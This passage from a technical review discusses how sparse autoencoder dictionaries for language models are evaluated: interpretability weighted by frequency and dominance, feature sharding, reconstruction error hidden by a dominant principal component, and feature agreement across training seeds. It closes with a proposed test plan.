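| It tracks a known quantity on new text, and removing it has the expected effect | A real dense signal | Keep it, and merge it with its opposite if it has one |
| Its subspace recurs across seeds but its direction does not | A real signal with arbitrary axes | Interpret the subspace, not the feature |
| Its firings divide into unrelated concepts that a wider dictionary represents separately | A blend of sparse features | Try a different L0 or a wider dictionary |
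| Its subspace does not recur, and removing it has no more effect than a matched control | An artifact of training | Consider a frequency penalty |
| It affects the output, but nothing predicts when it fires | Unknown | Keep it, and report it as unexplained |

A frequency penalty discourages dense features whether they are errors or real signals. If a real signal is present on every token and no feature may fire on more than 10% of tokens, the SAE must either split the signal across at least 10 features or leave part of it in the reconstruction error. Before using such a penalty, a researcher could train one SAE without it and test the densest features. After training with the penalty, they could check whether the new features together span the old dense subspace, which would indicate that the penalty had split the signals rather than removed an error.

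## Testing whether sparse features are interpretable and faithful

Dense features are a small part of most dictionaries, so the average interpretability score can be high even if none of the dense features is interpretable. Reconstruction scores have a similar weakness, because one very large signal can hide errors in the rest. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed corrections for both problems, and these can change which dictionaries and features score best.

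### Weighting interpretability by firing frequency

Automated interpretability tests a written description of a feature. In the version Smith and colleagues use, a language model reads texts on which the feature fires at different strengths or not at all, and describes what activates it. The model then uses the description to estimate how strongly the feature fires on new texts. The feature's score is the rank correlation between the estimated and actual activations.

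Researchers usually average this score over a uniform sample of features. Smith and colleagues argue that frequent features should count for more, because they are more likely to be active when someone examines a token. If $s_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and $p_j$ its firing frequency, the two averages are

$$S_{\text{uniform}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_j s_j, \qquad S_{\text{weighted}}=\frac{\sum_j p_j s_j}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

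The denominator of the weighted average is mean L0, so this average is the expected score of the feature behind a randomly chosen firing.

Weighting can reverse a ranking. Take the even and uneven dictionaries described earlier, which both have a mean L0 of 64, and give them invented scores:

| | Even | Uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Score of ordinary features | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Score of the 60 dense features | – | 0.20 |
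| Uniform average over live features | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Frequency-weighted average | 0.70 | 0.52 |

The uneven dictionary has a higher uniform average because its 60 dense features are only 0.6% of the live ones, but a lower weighted average because they account for 47% of the firings. Its dense features would need a score of about 0.59 for it to match the even dictionary on the weighted average.

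A uniform sample may also miss the dense features. If a researcher scores 100 live features sampled this way from the uneven dictionary, there is a 55% chance that none of them is dense, and weighting can't correct for features that nobody scored. It is better to sample firings at random from the corpus and score the features that fired. The plain average over those firings then estimates the weighted score.

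Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which most features detect specific pairs of words and the rest copy the activation, one feature per dimension. With 3,584 dimensions and 131,072 features, the copying features would make up only 2.7% of the dictionary, or 5.5% if each dimension needed one feature for positive values and another for negative values. The average interpretability score, with every feature weighted equally, would be excellent even though the dictionary explains almost nothing. A very high L0 would reveal the problem in this dictionary, but not in one with only 60 dense features.

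In their own SAEs, interpretability fell as firing frequency rose, at every sparsity level they tested. The SAEs trained with the frequency penalty showed the same trend but still had some features that were both frequent and interpretable.

The weighted average can also mislead, because it gives rare features little weight. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 gets 1/50,000 of the weight of one that fires on half of all tokens, so a dictionary could describe every rare concept badly and still score well. The weighted average also counts a weak firing as much as a strong one. Smith and colleagues recommend plotting both averages.

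### Ranking examples by activation strength

Zhang and Wang instead group features by mean dominance, a feature's share of the total activation on an input, averaged over all inputs. Unlike firing frequency, mean dominance accounts for activation strength. A feature that fires on 10% of tokens and supplies 2% of the activation each time has a mean dominance of 0.2%. One that fires on 1% of tokens and supplies 30% each time has a mean dominance of 0.3%, so the rarer feature is more dominant.

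They tested more than 600 SAEs of seven designs with a method called DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation):

1. Rank the eligible features by mean dominance, divide them into quarters, and draw 20 features from each quarter.
2. Show a language model the 20 sequences that activate a feature most, without the activation values, and ask for a description.
3. Sort the remaining sequences by activation, and form groups of 20 with high, middle and low activation.
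4. Show the model the description and one example from each group, and ask it to rank the three by activation strength. Repeat this for 20 questions.

The score is the share of questions with all three examples in the right order. Guessing would give one in six, or 17%.

The three groups avoid a problem with yes/no tests on random text. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 may not fire in the test sample, and then a wrong description gets a perfect score as long as it predicts no firing there. Similarly, if a feature fires on nearly every token, a wrong description gets a nearly perfect score if it predicts firing everywhere.

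The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is statistically significant ($p = 7 \times 10^{-8}$) but small, at 0.28 standard deviations, and the dominant features scored lower in 65% of the SAEs. The difference also varies by SAE design. The designs include P-annealing, which gradually moves the sparsity penalty from L1 toward L0, and gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly.

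| Design | Dominant quarter minus the rest, in points | Statistically significant | Median L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | −5.9 | Yes | 49 |
| TopK | −5.1 | Yes | 100 |
| Matryoshka | −4.0 | Yes | 50 |
| P-annealing | −3.2 | Borderline | 292 |
| ReLU | −1.1 | Yes | 354 |
| JumpReLU | +1.1 | No | 682 |
| Gated | +1.7 | No | 1,383 |

Zhang and Wang suspect that high L0 explains the two exceptions, because it spreads the activation across so many features that dominance means little. The gated SAEs typically had more active features than the activation had dimensions. On synthetic data with controlled sparsity, all 15 JumpReLU SAEs showed a significant difference, but only 3 of the 15 gated ones did. High L0 is therefore a better explanation for JumpReLU than for the gated design. This explanation is also hard to reconcile with another of their checks, in which they grouped the SAEs by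 L0 and found a significant difference in 50% to 68% of each group, including the one with L0 above 1,000.

The test is also too noisy to judge one SAE. If a feature's 20 answers are independent and about 63% are right, the standard error of its score is 11 points. For the difference between 20 dominant features and 60 others, this noise alone gives a standard error of 2.8 points, more than the average difference of 2.3 points. Reducing the standard error to 0.8 points would require about 250 dominant features and 750 others.

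### Is firing frequency the cause?

Dominant features fire more often than others, so the difference could come from frequency alone. To check this, Zhang and Wang paired each dominant feature with one from the other three quarters that had a similar frequency rank in the same SAE. The difference did not shrink, measuring 1.6 points without matching and 2.5 points with the strictest matching. However, only 55% of the dominant features had a match that close, and the densest ones were probably among those left out.

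In a panel of 28 SAEs, the difference stayed between 4 and 5 points when descriptions could be up to 60 words long instead of 15, so short descriptions don't explain it. On six SAEs, swapping the language models that wrote and judged the descriptions didn't change the direction of the difference, but it ranged from 3 to 19 points, so the size depends heavily on the models used.

It is less clear that the difference measures monosemanticity. In two SAEs where DAME gave differences of 11.8 and 9.5 points, a yes/no test on the same features showed almost no difference. The descriptions of dominant features were apparently just as good at predicting whether the feature fires, but worse at predicting how strongly. A feature can respond to one concept and still vary in strength for reasons that no short description covers.

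The synthetic tests, where the true concepts are known, also gave mixed results, so whether dominant features count as less monosemantic depends on the definition. Dominant features correlated more strongly with their best-matching true concept than other features did (0.45 compared with 0.27). But any one concept was slightly less consistently present when a dominant feature fired than when another feature did. On a scale where 1 means the concept is always present and 0 means it is present no more often than chance, dominant features scored 0.08 and other features 0.11 in dictionaries of 512 features.

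The result is weaker in larger models. Dominant features scored lower in only 42% to 50% of public SAEs for three Qwen3 models (8 to 32 billion parameters), which is no more than chance would give. For Gemma 2 9B, they scored lower in 75%. These percentages count only the direction of the difference, so a small average effect could still exist in Qwen3.

The study also found little evidence that a lower L0 makes features more interpretable by this measure. The number of active features correlated significantly with the ranking score in only 3.4% of the 88 combinations of design, dictionary size and model family, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. But most combinations had only three or six SAEs, too few to detect a moderate relationship.

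### A dictionary with no link to frequency

Bouzid and colleagues found no correlation between how often a feature fires and how interpretable it is. They studied a single SAE with 16,384 features and 256 active per token, trained on MAIRA-2, a model that writes radiology reports. Unusually, they scored nearly every feature instead of a sample. A language model read a feature's description and predicted whether the feature would fire on each of up to 200 new examples. The score was the F1 of those predictions, where random guessing gives about 0.5.

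Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75 for interpretability, and 46% scored below 0.5. The most frequent feature fired on 99.3% of tokens and scored 0.40, while another that fired on 86.8% scored 0.67. One of the most interpretable features, which represents a raised half of the diaphragm, scored 0.97 and fired on 159 of 500,000 tokens.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the other two studies. The test was yes/no, and its positive examples came from the top fifth of each feature's activations, so it didn't cover moderate activations. Zhang and Wang's difference also disappeared in a yes/no test. A correlation across features gives each one equal weight, so a few dense features can hardly affect it. If almost half of all scores are below chance, much of the variation may also be noise. The safest conclusion from the three studies is that features that activate more often tend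 to score lower on tests of activation strength, and that nobody has shown the same for yes/no tests.

Bouzid and colleagues also tested whether interpretable features affect the model's reports. They added a feature's direction to the activations at every token and compared the new report with the original. Even though they chose the 67 features mainly for their high scores, unrelated changes were more common than intended ones. The best feature produced only the intended change in 11.3% of reports. Adding a feature for "immediate notification of findings by telephone", which had a score of 0.86, instead produced a report of a collapsed lung that the original report had ruled out.

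Among 50 features with scores above 0.85, the more frequent ones had somewhat stronger intended effects (rank correlation 0.40). The researchers suggest that the model represents common concepts better. More frequent features may therefore be less interpretable in one test but give better control in another.

### Feature sharding

Zhang and Wang also describe feature sharding, a problem that the usual sparsity checks miss. In sharding, several features have nearly the same decoder direction but fire in different contexts. For example, one feature might fire for color in descriptions of clothing and another for color in descriptions of cars.

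Suppose color is relevant on 5% of tokens. A single feature could fire on all of them, or five shards could each fire on a separate 1%:

| | One feature | Five shards |
|---|---|---|
| Active features when color is relevant | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution to mean L0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | The same | The same |
| Dead features, if the dictionary has room for five | 4 | 0 |

Sharding leaves L0 unchanged and lowers the share of dead features, so a training method that revives dead features may encourage it. But a researcher who switches off one shard of the color feature removes color from only a fifth of the places where it matters. Counting live features will also overestimate the number of concepts in the dictionary.

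The clearest example is a pair of features in an SAE with 65,536 features for Pythia-160M. One fired on "the" and the other on possessives such as "his" and "whose". Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoder directions had a similarity of only 0.21. In the test texts, the first feature fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times.

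The researchers tested whether the two features have the same effect by adding each direction at the end of phrases such as "His ultimate", where neither feature was active. Both made "aim" more likely as the next word, by similar amounts and mostly in the same prompts. On average, they raised the word's logit by 0.47 more than control features with unrelated directions did. The test covers one target word and 18 prompts, so it shows a shared effect only on that word.

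It is unclear how common sharding is. Among pairs with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7, 21.5% fired at mostly separate positions. But in a matched comparison, so did 80% of pairs with dissimilar directions, because most unrelated features rarely fire together. So separate firing is evidence of sharding only when the features also have similar directions and related contexts. A language model was given the contexts of the separate-firing pairs without being told how the pairs had been selected. It consistently labeled 15.8% of the pairs as two variants of one concept and left more than half unclassified.

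Some of these pairs may not be defects. In another SAE, one feature fired on "they" and a similar one on "he" and "she". Singular and plural pronouns are different concepts with much in common, so it makes sense for their directions to be similar.

Near-duplicate directions are more common among dominant features. In the median SAE, dominant features had 1.64 times as many near-duplicate neighbors as the average live feature, so a check for sharding should start with the most dominant quarter of features.

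### When one direction hides the reconstruction error

Interpretability and reconstruction often conflict. Across 246 sparse autoencoders from the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of −0.66 between automated interpretability and how well the model predicted text from the reconstruction. The correlation was −0.88 in dictionaries of 4,096 features. A dictionary therefore needs a separate test of each, but the usual reconstruction score is not always reliable.

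In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trace the problem to massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. The constant outliers that cause dead features mainly shift the mean, but massive activations add variance because they occur on only some tokens. Suppose an activation has 2,000 dimensions with a variance of 1 each, and on one token in 100 the value in one dimension jumps to 1,000. Those jumps add a variance of about 9,900, or 83% of the total.

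In the middle layers of the ten language models they studied, the first principal component (PC1) held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs this one direction well gets a high score whatever happens to the rest. If $w$ is the share of variance on PC1, the share of variance that the SAE misses is

$$E_{\text{total}} = w\,E_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,E_{\text{rest}}.$$

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term was negligible and

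$$E_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{E_{\text{total}}}{1-w}.$$

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance, but most of that variance was along the first principal component (PC1). Excluding PC1, the SAE missed 33% of the variance, about 890 times its total error of about 0.04%. The other directions presumably contain most of the information about the text. Across the models, standard SAEs missed between 12% and 33% of the variance when PC1 was excluded.

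The correction matters much less for many released dictionaries. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the median corrected error was 1.02 to 1.05 times the total error. The ratio was 2.1 in Gemma Scope 2 and 99 in Qwen Scope, whose training excluded tokens with extreme activations. When Delisle and Tan also excluded such tokens from the test, the Qwen Scope ratio fell to about 1.03.

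Much of this depends on preprocessing. OpenAI's SAEs center and normalize every token, which stops a few tokens from dominating the variance. For one of these dictionaries, the ratio was 1.03 on normalized activations and 10.9 on the original ones. Leaving out the first position in each text can also help. This reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but PC1 still accounted for 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

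An SAE with low error in every direction could still lose information that someone needs. Smith and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognize harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and others from SAE reconstructions of those activations. On requests like those in training, using the reconstructions lowered performance by only 0.002. On new datasets and new attempts to get around the model's safeguards, the drop was 0.048, and training the SAE further on chat data reduced it only to 0.039. The classifiers trained on the original activations were nearly perfect on both sets.

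### Agreement between seeds

Training an SAE from a different random seed gives a partly different dictionary. Delisle and Tan count a feature as shared if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some feature in the other SAE. At 0.7, about half of each direction's squared length lies along the other. In earlier work on Llama 3 8B, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that only about 30% of features were shared.

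Delisle and Tan found that the features that matter most to a model are less stable across runs than other features, although we would expect them to be more stable. They ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 in a random 50. In the five most affected models, 5% to 11% of the top 50 were shared between runs, compared with 47% to 63% of the whole dictionary.

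The cause is that there are many ways to build one direction from several features. Suppose an activation consists only of 10 units along PC1. One feature that points along PC1 can reconstruct it with an activation of 10. So can two features that point 60° to either side of PC1, each with an activation of 10, because their sideways parts cancel:

| | One aligned feature | Two tilted features |
|---|---|---|
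| Reconstruction along PC1 | 10 | 5 + 5 |
| Sideways error | 0 | +8.7 − 8.7 = 0 |
| Sum of activations | 10 | 20 |
| Effect of removing one feature | PC1 disappears | Half of PC1 disappears, and 8.7 units of sideways error appear |

TopK does not favor either of the two as long as both fit within $k$, so each run learns its own combination. Each model had between 38 and 106 such tilted features, about 1% of its live features, and almost none were shared between runs. These features rank as very important mainly because removing one disrupts the cancellation. When the researchers removed only the part of a top feature outside PC1, the increase in loss was still 88% to 100% of the increase from removing the whole feature.

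A penalty on the sum of activations should favor the single aligned feature. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2. At the strongest setting, sharing among the top 50 features rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Mean L0 only went from 64.00 to 63.47 and the corrected error stayed at 13.9%, so neither metric reflected the change in the important features from mostly arbitrary to mostly reproducible.

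The simple account can't explain all of this, because the penalty didn't eliminate the tilted features. The number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to 1,307 per SAE, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, but different runs now found mostly the same ones. The penalty seems to make the choice of features less arbitrary, rather than just replacing many tilted features with one aligned feature.

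SAE design matters for the same reason. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared 95% to 100% of their top 50 features in every model tested. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs shared far fewer wherever PC1 dominated. This is one reason to use an L1 penalty, although it also tends to shrink activations.

### Removing the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan propose a correction that leaves the sparsity rule unchanged. They compute the direction of PC1 from the training activations, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on what remains. When they insert the reconstruction into the language model, they add the component back because the model needs it.

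In the affected models, sharing among the top 50 features rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The corrected error also fell, by 34% for Qwen 2.5 7B and by 1–5% for the others. Part of this gain comes from the PC1 component, which adds a number per token that L0 doesn't count. Most of the gain remained with 63 active features plus PC1, instead of 64.

A researcher with an existing SAE can instead rank only the features whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is below 0.01. This excludes 1% to 4% of the live features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 were shared. These features affect the model less, though. In GPT-2, removing one raised the loss by an average of 0.013, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50.

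Neither correction removes the dictionary's dependence on the seed, since sharing across all features stayed between 44% and 68%. Some of that instability may be harmless, because *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that many unstable features lie in subspaces that recur. The correction also does little where PC1 is not dominant. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounted for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top features were already shared.

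Automated interpretability scores for the most important features rose for GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen, but fell for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Sparse probing accuracy, averaged over four tasks, changed by less than one point in every model.

Delisle and Tan also used the top features to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are". They counted a success only if the model didn't switch when a noun other than the subject changed. With the original ranking, this never worked on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With the SAEs trained without PC1, it worked in 7%, 38% and 2% of cases, respectively. Reproducible features therefore don't necessarily provide good control over a model's output.

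How researchers remove a feature also affects how important it appears. Setting a feature to zero creates an activation the model may never produce. When researchers replaced nonzero activations in GPT-2 with other nonzero values of the same feature, 83% of the top 50 features were already shared without any correction. In Pythia-1.4B the figure was only 27.5%, so the problem doesn't come entirely from setting features to zero.

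### Ordinary neurons as a baseline

Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, so its features should be clearly more useful than the model's existing units. In 2023 this seemed easy to achieve. Zhang and Wang recount that OpenAI researchers wrote descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,000 neurons (0.3%) had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

The 2026 findings make neurons a much stronger baseline, especially Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function. But we can't compare the 90% with the 0.3%, because the 2023 score required a short description to predict activations closely on new text, whereas a neuron can have one main function and still fire weakly on many other things. Counting poles instead of neurons also doubles the number of units. Shone and Dunlap's low rate of unrelated concepts applies only to what a neuron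 adds to the output, which can be simpler than the range of texts that activate it.

In the radiology SAE, 1.8% of features scored above 0.75, but this means little unless we know what percentage of neurons in the same model would. A fair comparison would use the same texts, the same language model as judge and the same description length for both features and neurons.

A comparison of neurons with SAE features would also cover how many units a reader has to look at. In an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, the 7.8% of activations that Tigges and colleagues left on would be 780 active neurons per token, far more than the usual L0 of an SAE. Arora and colleagues nevertheless report that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Which basis is sparser may depend on whether we count every active unit or only those that matter for a particular output.

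Single coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, so principal components are a better baseline there. Delisle and Tan compared SAEs with 64 active units on each token to two versions of principal component analysis, including one that chose the best 64 components for each token. The SAEs had a lower corrected error than both.

### A test plan

The tests below cover a dictionary's interpretability, its reconstruction and its stability. The first four need only one trained SAE.

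| Test | What to report | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability by group | Average score for each range of firing frequency and each quarter of mean dominance, next to the uniform and frequency-weighted averages | The most frequent or most dominant features score much lower than the rest |
| Sharding | Pairs of live features with a decoder similarity above 0.7, and how often they fire together | Many such pairs fire in related contexts but almost never together |
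| Corrected reconstruction | PC1's share of the variance, the error outside PC1, and the rise in the model's loss | The corrected error is many times the total error |
| Ablation | Rise in loss when each feature is set to zero, and when other values of the same feature replace its activations | The two methods pick out different features as important |
| Agreement between seeds | Share of features that recur, for the whole dictionary and for the 50 most important | Important features recur less often than average |
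| Baseline | The same interpretability test on neurons or principal components from the same layer | The dictionary scores no better |

PC1's share of the variance is a sensible first measurement because it takes little compute and affects how to read the ablation and seed results. If the share is high, the researcher can check whether the first position or a few extreme tokens cause it, and either exclude them or train with PC1 removed. The corrected formula assumes that the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, so measuring the error outside PC1 directly is safer.

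Running both a yes/no interpretability test and a ranking test on the same features would show whether a low score comes from when a feature fires or from how strongly it fires. Because frequency and dominance groups overlap, it also helps to compare dominant features with others of similar frequency. Very rare features need extra text to provide enough examples. Without it, the test covers only the more common features, as in DAME, which requires a minimum number of firings.

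Training two more SAEs with different seeds is enough for a first estimate of agreement, because three SAEs give three pairs to compare. Features that recur across them are better candidates for steering or for tracing how the model reaches an answer.
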